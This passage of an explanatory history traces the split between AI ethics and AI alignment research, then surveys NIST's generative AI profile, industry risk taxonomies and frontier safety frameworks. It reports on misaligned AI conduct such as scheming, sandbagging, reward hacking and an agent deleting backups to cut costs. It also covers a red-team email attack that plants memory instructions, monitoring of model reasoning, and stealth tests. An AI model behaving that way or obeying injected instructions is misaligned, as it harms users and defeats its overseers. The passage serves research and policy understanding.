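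The critics had a good point about the pause itself, because a ban on training larger models would have left GPT-4 on sale, along with every hiring tool and risk score already in use. But the letter's proposals on auditing and liability would have covered existing products. These proposals were close to the four authors' priorities of transparency and accountability, so the two sides disagreed more about the reasons for regulation than about its content.

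The Future of Life Institute seems to have accepted some of this. That October it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, calling for three US policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats."

### What each side argues

Bristow and colleagues present both cases as stereotypes, because few people hold every part of either, and capitalise "Ethics" and "Alignment" to make this clear. They also withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who commented on drafts, which suggests that relations between the two communities were tense.

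Ethics researchers argue for putting present harms first because AI is already harming people. Some people lose jobs, credit or their liberty because of biased software, and the harm falls mostly on groups that were already disadvantaged. In these researchers' view, the causes are social as well as technical, so a better objective function will not remove them. They find the evidence for extinction scenarios thin, and object when people assign probabilities to such scenarios. They also distrust a community that consists largely of affluent, highly educated white men and claims to speak for humanity.

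Ethics researchers also make an argument about corporate power that does not depend on whether the severe risks are real. A company that warns that its technology is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power to investors and recruits. It can ask for regulation of hypothetical future systems while avoiding questions about copyright, privacy and pay. Heavy regulation might also protect it from smaller competitors.

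People who put severe risks first point out that AI capabilities are growing quickly and unpredictably, and that nobody has a reliable method for making a system's goals compatible with those of people. They worry that if developers keep going, they may build autonomous agents that nobody can control, and they think it would be futile to correct today's biases while ignoring this danger. These researchers complain that critics answer them with words such as "fetish" and "pseudo-religious" instead of arguments, and dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what agents built on them might do. That dismissal is harder to defend now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, though their existence does not show that people will lose control of them.

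Bristow and colleagues think the main disagreement is about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Most of the other disagreements follow from it, including how to divide money and attention and whether to assume good faith. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to reason as utilitarians, adding up effects on everyone, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off. So two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could still disagree about what to fund.

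The two communities also differ, rather oddly, in what they expect of developers. Ethics researchers hold developers responsible for solving the problems, even though they see those problems as social, which should make them hard for an engineer to solve. Alignment researchers see technical problems that developers could in principle solve, yet many think competition between companies and countries leaves individual developers little choice.

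Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identify two arguments that discourage cooperation. The *distraction argument* is that unlikely catastrophes take talent, funding and attention away from harms that are already happening. This is plausible for a single research budget, but it needs evidence that the two causes compete, and some safety researchers deny that their side has more resources. The *scoping argument* is that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to carry out. The history of company standards partly contradicts this. Microsoft turned fairness into numerical targets in 2022, when neither Microsoft nor Google had a launch test for a model's hidden goals.

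### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics went further and questioned where the alignment community's ideas come from. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, members of these movements hope that technology will transform human beings, carry them into space or produce intelligence far beyond theirs. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. The charge had already become prominent during the dispute over the pause letter, as Popular Science reported in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*.

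Their paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. They argue that engineers can test a system for safety if they know what it is for. Nobody can specify everything a general intelligence is for, so nobody can test it properly, and developers should build systems for defined tasks instead. An alignment researcher could accept most of this. Stuart Russell and his co-authors made a similar point in 2015, writing that a proof of safety is only as good as its assumptions and requirements.

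Those who reject the critique call it unfair and say it lumps together logically distinct ideas. They add that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people working on it believe. The second reply is strong for individual findings, since the CoinRun agents ran past the coin regardless of anyone's beliefs. It is weaker on priorities, because if most of a field's funders and researchers share an unusual philosophy, that could well affect which risks they study or overlook.

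Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the *concept* of AI safety from particular *conceptions* of it, a distinction they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Almost everyone supports the concept. One conception gives artificial general intelligence a central and desirable place in human history, and people can reject it without giving up on safety. Bristow and colleagues also note that the critics are unsure how many AI developers hold TESCREAL beliefs.

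### Companies break up teams on both sides

While the communities argued about which of them companies favoured, companies were breaking up teams from both.

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off what remained of its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and that a reorganisation had already cut it to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and its rules, but lost people who had helped teams follow them. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products.

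In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

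The three cases differ. Meta and OpenAI moved many of the people to other teams, and a team inside a product group may influence the product more than a separate one. Even so, the OpenAI case makes it hard to argue that companies protect alignment research at the expense of ethics. Staff on both sides found that companies gave their work lower priority when they were in a hurry to release something.

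Microsoft also continued its research on responsible AI. Microsoft researchers including Solon Barocas and Hanna Wallach, who both took part in the first FAT/ML workshop, helped write *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). This review of recent studies reports real progress but finds that practitioners still have limited training and uneven support from their organisations.

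### Researchers who reject the division

Some researchers objected to the split soon after the two communities began holding separate conferences. In January 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of concerns are connected, because the techniques and institutions people build for today's systems will affect how well they cope with more capable ones. A regulator that has learned to inspect credit-scoring software, for instance, will be better prepared to inspect an autonomous agent.

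Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone attacked the labels themselves in a paper for AIES in 2020. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions:

- Does the research concern present systems or much more advanced ones?
- Will the effects come soon or in the distant future?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme are they?

Research can be near-term because it studies present-day systems and also long-term because it studies lasting effects. A court's risk score is a simple present-day system, but if it leads to more policing of the same districts year after year, the effects could last for generations.

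Bristow and colleagues add that there are many more than two camps. Open-source developers, security specialists, investors and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible all have views that fit neither stereotype. They also list much common ground between ethics and alignment researchers, who mostly agree that technology companies do not take their responsibilities seriously enough, that competition makes this worse, and that governments should regulate. Among other remedies, Bristow and colleagues recommend testing disputed claims empirically and publicly acknowledging when the other side is right.

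Some researchers see no value in bridging the divide. Others would want the alignment side to concede something first, such as that talk of extinction benefits companies whether or not the risk is real.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged to be mainly about one of the two fields. This left 6,442 papers. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They labeled authors the same way, based on all their papers. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, which gave a network of 4,564 authors.

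They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. They also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people. To compare the results with chance, they shuffled the authors' labels and, in a second test, rewired the links at random while keeping each person's number of links the same.

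| | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within one community | 83.1% | Not given | Not given |
| Chains through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Chains through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% | Not given |

For the first row Roytburg and Miller say only that chance would very rarely give so high a figure (p well below 0.01). Their other results allow a rough estimate of what it would give. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating with one another, and ethics researchers 68.2%. Those figures match the overall 83.1% if about 47% of collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36% joined two ethics researchers and 17% joined one of each. Safety researchers then filled a share *s* of all the places in these collaborations, where

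*s* = 0.47 + 0.17/2 ≈ 0.55.

If people had chosen partners without regard to field, the share of collaborations within one community would have been

*s*² + (1 − *s*)² ≈ 0.51.

So the real figure is 83% against roughly 51% by chance, which is a substantial divide.

However, those three kinds of collaboration add up to 100%, with no category for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each to one side. They describe the 83.1% as covering authors who work exclusively in one field, which suggests they excluded them. If so, the figure omits the half of the network most likely to collaborate across fields.

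The finding that a few people connect the fields is much weaker. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of the connections, but their detailed results are for the top 5% of *authors*. Those authors carry 88.1% of the chains, and would carry 86.4% even if the labels meant nothing. A few prolific people connect everyone else in most co-authorship networks, so nearly all of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics.

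The last row of the table shows that the communities are further apart than chance would make them. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% of mixed pairs, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly more distant from one another than from safety researchers.

The keywords can also mislabel researchers. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a researcher who helps banks explain loan refusals would count at least partly as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, where much alignment research appears. Their main result probably still holds, because labeling errors would tend to make a division look smaller than it is, but 83.1% is not a precise measure of that division.

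### Silence and refusal

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what papers contain rather than who wrote them. They collected all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES up to July 2025 and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers, for a total of 3,555. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as "disengaged".

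That category took in 95.4% of the papers with an available full text. The other 163 divided as follows:

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence: combines topics from both fields without discussing their disagreements | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging: discusses the disagreements and looks for joint solutions | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: rejects the other field's approach | 26 | 6 | 32 |

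Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. One argues that fears of losing control depend on abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely to combine ethics and safety concerns in either way. These findings fit the complaints on both sides, since ethics researchers do attack the alignment agenda more often, and safety researchers often mention ethical concerns without engaging with the field that studies them.

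The 95.4% figure needs more caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring cannot show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, which was true of 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. Someone who measures how well speech recognisers handle regional accents has no particular reason to discuss deceptive alignment. To show that such omissions are unusual, one would need the same figure for other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

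The choice of papers also raises the figure, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded work on "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research. They call this work a natural candidate for bridging the two communities.

The scoring was uncertain too. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures do not reflect independent judgements. They randomly drew only 100 of the 272 from the papers the model had classified as disengaged. If even 2% of that large group were misclassified, about 67 papers would be missing from the 163.

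Their comparison of subject matter is more informative. The table gives examples of the risks that each field studies mostly alone and the risks that both study.

| Mostly ethics | Both | Mostly safety |
|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and injustice | Systems that nobody can explain | Catastrophic risks |
| No way to challenge an automated decision | Misleading benchmarks | Tampering with reward signals |
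| Software that manages workers | Weak governance | Self-improving agents |
| Collecting data without consent | Changes between training and use | Collusion between AI agents |
| Unequal environmental effects | Malicious use | Written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer |

The two communities ask different questions even about the subjects they share. When conditions change between training and use, for example, ethics researchers ask whether a model that was fair in one hospital stays fair in another, while safety researchers ask whether an agent still performs well. A combined study would need much the same data for both questions.

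The two fields overlap most directly in work on human values. Roughly a third of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. The bridging papers typically apply a safety method, such as learning a reward from people's preferences, to an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. Technical work on robustness rarely connects the two fields. None of the 59 bridging papers is about resistance to adversarial attacks, which a fifth of the disengaged papers cover.

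### What companies publish

Companies employ many of the best-known researchers in both communities, but most firms that do AI research publish nothing on its ethics. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) identified 519 companies that held an AI patent and had published at least one AI paper between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 65.5% had published no responsible AI research. More than 250 companies took part in each of ten leading general AI conferences, compared with 33 at FAccT and 28 at AIES.

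The conference comparison exaggerates the difference. FAccT, AIES and a third, smaller ethics conference published 851 papers in total from 2018 to 2022, while the ten general conferences published more than 63,000, so many more companies had a chance to appear at the general ones. The share of papers with a company co-author is a fairer measure. Over those years, it stayed between about 20% and 23% at the ethics conferences and rose from 29% to 37% at the general ones.

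IBM, Google and Microsoft are exceptions, and published responsible AI research at rates similar to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three ethics conferences had at least one author from industry. Google researchers were on ten and Microsoft researchers on nine. But when company researchers wrote without academic partners, they concentrated on explainability, privacy and algorithmic fairness, and wrote less about human rights and the environment. Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies' patents seldom cite responsible AI research. This is only weak evidence about their products, since a company can test for bias without patenting anything.

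This count largely omits alignment research. Ahmed and colleagues trained their responsible AI classifier on papers from the three ethics conferences, so it was likely to miss work that resembled the safety literature. They also counted only peer-reviewed publications and stopped at 2022.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI from 2020 to March 2025 and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each receive far more citations for their papers on safety and reliability than leading universities do. Their influence comes mostly from work on alignment and on testing models before release. Citations measure attention rather than quality, and researchers are bound to cite the companies whose models they study. Still, a few developers of the most capable models dominate published alignment research, while most of the companies that build or sell other AI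 products publish nothing on either subject.

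## The NIST generative AI profile and later risk taxonomies

Early fairness standards mostly dealt with classifiers, systems that assign a label or score to a person, picture or recording. Testers can count a classifier's errors and compare them between groups. A language model can write about anything, so the risk taxonomies of the next few years mainly sorted kinds of harmful text. Agents also take actions, and the newest lists sort the ways those actions can go wrong or attackers can take control of the agents. A 2024 US government draft included misaligned goals, but the final text omitted them, and a list by computer security specialists later included them.

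### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and technical standards. On 26 January 2023 it published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The project took 18 months, according to Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

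NIST spent much of that time on consultation. Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework* describes the steps. NIST asked the public what the framework should achieve and published a summary of the answers in October 2021. It issued a concept paper that December and a first draft in March 2022. It revised the draft after a workshop, published the second version in August and held another workshop in October.

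The framework divides the work into four functions. The bank from the start of this history, whose lending model may turn down too many applicants from one ethnic group, would go through them roughly like this:

- **Govern:** the bank decides who answers for the model and how much risk it will accept.
- **Map:** it works out what the model is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** it compares refusal rates for equally creditworthy applicants from different groups.
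- **Manage:** it decides which problems to fix first, and whether to keep using the model.

NIST applies "govern" to every stage of an organisation's risk management, and the other three to particular systems.

The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system (NIST, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, 2023). Such a system does its job reliably, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and faults, and protects privacy. People can understand how it works and what its output means. The organisation behind it is open about the system and answers for it, and keeps harmful bias under control. Organisations have to balance these characteristics. The bank, for instance, cannot check its refusals for ethnic bias without some data on applicants' ethnicity, which reduces their privacy. The characteristics largely match Microsoft's six principles, except for inclusiveness, and none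 of them refers to the goal a system has learned. NIST is now revising the framework.

Voluntary guidance can have legal effects. Sheppard Mullin's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) mentions a proposed state law that would give companies a defence if they followed a recognised risk framework. NIST's framework is among the most frequently cited in the United States.

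### The twelve risks of generative AI

A "profile" applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told NIST to write one for generative AI. NIST published a draft on 29 April 2024, and NIST (2024) asked for comments by 2 June. The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), followed in July and defines twelve risks:

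| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system states confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing needed to train and run models |
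| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally entangled with it |
| Information integrity | Disinformation, and content that blurs fact and fiction |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets |
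| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Outside data and components that nobody has vetted or can trace |

NIST drew on public comments and an open working group to write the profile. The group concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents, so most of the suggested actions concern those four subjects. NIST included only risks with existing empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems.

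NIST did not apply this rule evenly. It kept the entry on weapons even though it cited recent research in which language models gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine does, and acknowledged that existing tools could not yet do some of what the entry describes. NIST may have kept the entry because the executive order had singled out such weapons for attention.

### Misaligned goals in the draft and the final text

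The April draft covered misaligned goals in its entry on human-AI configuration, which was an odd place for them. As quoted in Sheppard Mullin's summary, the entry included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" alongside emotional entanglement and excessive trust.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI more intelligent than people, asked for a misalignment category separate from human-AI configuration. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) argued that misalignment needs its own measurements and precautions, and that it can arise without any human interaction. MIRI wanted the new category to include deception, manipulation, power-seeking and unwanted goal-directed behaviour. Human-AI configuration would keep aversion to algorithms, over-reliance, treating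 systems as human, and emotional entanglement.

The final definition of human-AI configuration contains almost exactly those four. NIST removed the phrases on goals and deceptive behaviour and did not move them to a category for misalignment. It thus made half of the change that MIRI had asked for, whether or not MIRI's letter was the cause.

The rule on speculative risks probably explains the other half. MIRI itself had conceded that current systems lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous. But it also linked to the CoinRun experiments and to research on sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. So there was evidence of misaligned behaviour but not of a catastrophe, and much the same was true of the weapons entry.

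MIRI also suggested that evaluators check whether a system can evade or manipulate an evaluation, and that red teams test a powerful system as if it were working against its own safeguards. It added that developers should not assume a risk is small because it is hard to measure.

The final profile covers deception under confabulation. NIST explains that language models predict likely words, which produces some false statements as well as true ones, and that a model may deceive people by claiming to be human. Such deception is an unintended by-product of prediction. In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group the twelve risks, placing human-AI configuration under misuse by humans.

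NIST's work on more severe risks also focused on misuse at first. When NIST released the final profile, its AI Safety Institute published draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. The government renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In January 2026, CAISI asked for comments on the security of AI agents, and its examples of risks included models that pursue misaligned objectives with no attacker involved. *NIST AI 600-1* (2026), an unsigned web guide, reported early that year that the generative AI profile had not changed, and predicted that an initiative CAISI began in February would lead to guidance on agents.

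### Industry lists, from harmful text to rogue agents

Companies and industry bodies meanwhile wrote their own taxonomies. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* in 2021. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, classified hazards so that it could test chatbots for them. IBM put an AI Risk Atlas online for its customers. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of failures in agents. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws, issued a catalogue of threats to agents in February 2025 and a top-ten list that December.

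*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a large database of AI risks that also includes the first three, and the table follows the database's coding for them.

| List | Main purpose | Entry on misaligned or deceptive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2021 | Research on language models | None on misaligned goals |
| MLCommons, 2024 and 2025 | Testing chatbots' answers | None |
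| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | Guidance for customers | None in the version coded; "misaligned actions" in a later set of agent risks |
| Microsoft's red team, 2025 | Safety and security of agents | None on hidden goals |
| OWASP threats, February 2025 | Security of agents | "Misaligned and deceptive behaviors" |
| OWASP top ten, December 2025 | Security of agents | "Rogue agents" |

DeepMind's list has been the most influential, with 1,106 citations by November 2025. Its 2022 version has six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It uses the word "deception" for the worry that human-like conversation makes it easier to nudge or manipulate users, a risk the DeepMind researchers labelled "anticipated" rather than "observed". Their later work differs in covering the risk of AI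 systems with their own goals, which Slattery and colleagues found in DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy for evaluating generative AI and its 2024 report on AI assistants.

MLCommons had a practical reason to leave a model's goals out of its risk taxonomy. Its AILuminate benchmark tests a chatbot with prompts in twelve categories, including violent crimes, self-harm, hate and privacy, and grades the answers. A grader can see whether an answer explains how to make a bomb, but not why a model refused to explain it, so a model that behaves well because it expects a test would get good marks.

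IBM's Atlas was much broader, covering 16 of the 24 kinds of risk in the database. The entry IBM added for agents describes actions that conflict with human values or policies. Its examples include an agent that schemes to achieve its goal and one that applies a learned goal wrongly in a new situation, which is close to goal misgeneralization.

Microsoft's red team sorted failures of AI agents by whether they concern safety or security, and by whether they are new with agents or already known. Many involve an attacker. In the team's case study, an attacker emails an assistant an instruction to remember to forward certain messages. The attack worked 40% of the time, and more than 80% once the researchers had told the assistant to check its memory before replying. The entries closest to misalignment are an agent that misreads its instructions and one that puts its assigned task before people's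 safety. In both cases, the agent is trying to do the task someone gave it.

OWASP's February catalogue went further, describing agents that carry out harmful or forbidden actions, and may answer deceptively, to reach their objectives. The December top ten separates two problems that can look the same from outside. In "agent goal hijack", an attacker changes the agent's goal. "Rogue agents" covers agents that depart from their intended function. OWASP defines these mainly as malicious or compromised, but its examples include scheming and reward hacking. In one example, an agent told to cut cloud costs does so by deleting backups, much like the bank's agent that deletes the records of bad debts.

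It makes sense that security specialists recognized this risk early. They routinely ask what a component could do if it turned hostile, whatever the cause, and MIRI had wanted NIST to test AI systems the same way. The usual security remedies, such as narrow permissions, activity logs and a way to cut off an agent, work to some extent even if nobody knows the agent's goal, but they only limit the damage. If an agent learned the wrong goal in training, a search for signs of tampering would find nothing wrong, because nobody tampered with it.

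### Misaligned goals in 74 frameworks

Slattery and colleagues, mostly from MIT and the University of Queensland, maintain a database that allows a wider comparison. It held 43 frameworks when it opened in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The current version has 74 frameworks, containing 1,725 risks.

To build the taxonomy, the researchers copied each risk in its authors' own words, and one person assigned it to the best-fitting of 24 subdomains. They had started from DeepMind's 2022 list and changed it whenever risks did not fit. AI safety failures were among the most common risks that did not fit, so the researchers added a seventh domain to DeepMind's six. One of its subdomains is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* mentions reward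 hacking, goal misgeneralisation and the use of deception to gain power in its definition of this subdomain.

| Domain or subdomain | Share of frameworks | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (whole domain) | 70% | 14% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Privacy and security (whole domain) | 67% | 13% |
| Compromise of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations (whole domain) | 78% | 26% |
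| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 7% |

The whole domains are a poor comparison for a single subdomain, since the 70% includes toxic content and the 67% includes security flaws. In the narrower rows, misaligned goals are a little less common than discrimination or privacy. But they make up slightly more of the individual risks, presumably because frameworks that cover the subject divide it more finely.

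The gap is wider among companies. Of the 15 frameworks in the researchers' tables with a first author from industry, only four (27%) include AI pursuing its own goals, compared with 31 of the other 57 that they could code (54%). Twelve of the 15 include discrimination or toxicity. The group is small, and six of the 15 come from DeepMind, but the pattern fits the history of company principles.

The database also records how authors explain each risk. They attribute 71% of the discrimination risks and 74% of the risks from AI pursuing its own goals to the AI system rather than to people. They describe 78% of the discrimination risks as unintentional, but 52% of the goal risks as intentional, meaning an expected result of pursuing a goal.

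### What the counts leave out

Assigning each risk to only one category can hide part of what a framework contains. The information security entry in NIST's profile covers both hacking with AI and attacks on AI systems, and its entry on bias includes worse performance for some groups. Yet the database lists no NIST risk under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" or "unequal performance across groups", most likely because the coder filed each entry under its other subject. A phrase about misaligned goals inside a longer entry, like the one in NIST's draft, could be missed in the same way.

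The 74 texts are also not a random sample. Slattery and colleagues found 43 through a systematic search, citations and expert suggestions, and added the other 31 from later recommendations. They excluded texts in languages other than English and those limited to one industry or one category of risk. The 74 do not include Microsoft's agent taxonomy or OWASP's lists. Three successive DeepMind lists count separately, and an obscure preprint counts as much as NIST's profile, which many companies use. The researchers have not yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. They say their funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had no part in the work.

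A count of mentions also doesn't measure how likely or how serious a risk is. The same group, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, surveyed 272 experts about this in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years on current trends. These are judgements rather than measurements, and because three-quarters of the risks reached that 10% threshold, they give a company little guidance on what to test first.

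## Frontier safety frameworks and codes of conduct for models

A risk taxonomy doesn't specify what a company should do once it finds a risk. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable models have tried to specify this in frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules that link dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. Some have also written codes of conduct for their models, to use in training. Alignment research has influenced both kinds of document far more than it influenced the principles and checklists.

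### Responsible scaling

The frameworks came from the AI safety community. In 2023 the nonprofit now called METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, promoted the idea of a "responsible scaling policy". Under such a policy, a developer would state in advance which capabilities would make its current precautions inadequate, and test for them as its models improved. If a model developed one of these capabilities before stronger precautions were ready, the developer would stop.

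Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Anthropic based the policy's AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had some ability to act autonomously.

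This approach differs from a responsible AI review, which usually starts from a product's intended use. A language model has too many uses to review one at a time, so the frameworks focus on abilities that would be dangerous in almost any product. This partly answers Gebru and Torres's objection that nobody can test a system without a defined purpose, but only for the few dangers a developer has thought to list.

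### From a bioweapons test to a safeguard

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a threshold works. The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

In one of the tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans from a control group with only the internet scored 25% on average, and plans from a group that also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and applied Level 3 as a precaution.

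Level 3 has two parts. To limit misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations in real time and block detailed help with such weapons. In an earlier experiment on another Claude model, similar classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to bypass safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. To protect the model from theft, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store the model.

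The rule worked much as intended, because a test result led to safeguards that Anthropic had described beforehand. But Anthropic also set the threshold, ran the test and judged the result. The danger was deliberate misuse by people, so the company could choose safeguards without knowing anything about the model's goals.

Anthropic dealt with misaligned goals under a different threshold. Once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to argue in writing that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. None of the checklists in this history required anything similar. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version for Claude Opus 4, in which it described the risk of sabotage as "very low, but not completely negligible". It reasoned that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage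 without someone noticing.

### Misaligned goals in four frameworks

Other developers soon followed with frameworks of their own.

| Framework | First version | Main capabilities covered | Misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Weapons; automated AI research | A written case above a research threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Related abilities under study since 2025 |
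| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Weapons; hacking; AI research; manipulation | Tests of the abilities that deception needs, since 2025 |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Weapons; hacking; advanced autonomy | Loss of control, added by 2026 |

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels of risk, from low to critical, and allowed the company to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to two, high and critical. It also stopped tracking persuasion and added a list of "research categories", dangers that it thought possible but could not yet measure well enough to set thresholds. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and undermining safeguards are the two categories that matter for alignment.

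The first version of Google DeepMind's framework was mainly about misuse. The second, in February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment. To undermine human control in secret, a model must be able to work out its own situation and act without its overseers noticing. A model that lacks either ability poses little danger of this kind, whatever its goals. Google could therefore test for the abilities and leave the harder question of goals for later.

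The framework set two levels. At the first, a model is capable enough that, without additional safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it could undermine human control. The proposed safeguard was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second, the model could undermine human control even while its reasoning is monitored, and Google had not settled on a safeguard for that.

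Google DeepMind researchers built 16 tests, five of stealth and 11 of a model's awareness of its own situation. None of the models they tested in 2025 showed worrying levels of either, but that may not hold for more capable models. In September 2025, the third version of Google's framework extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any customer used it.

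Under its framework, Microsoft first quickly screened its most capable models on general benchmarks. It then assessed those that did well enough more deeply for the three dangers in the table. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. The framework was stricter than Microsoft's 2022 Standard, which had let teams write a plan for managing a gap in human oversight, but the framework applied to far fewer systems.

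### The Seoul commitments, the EU code and SB 53

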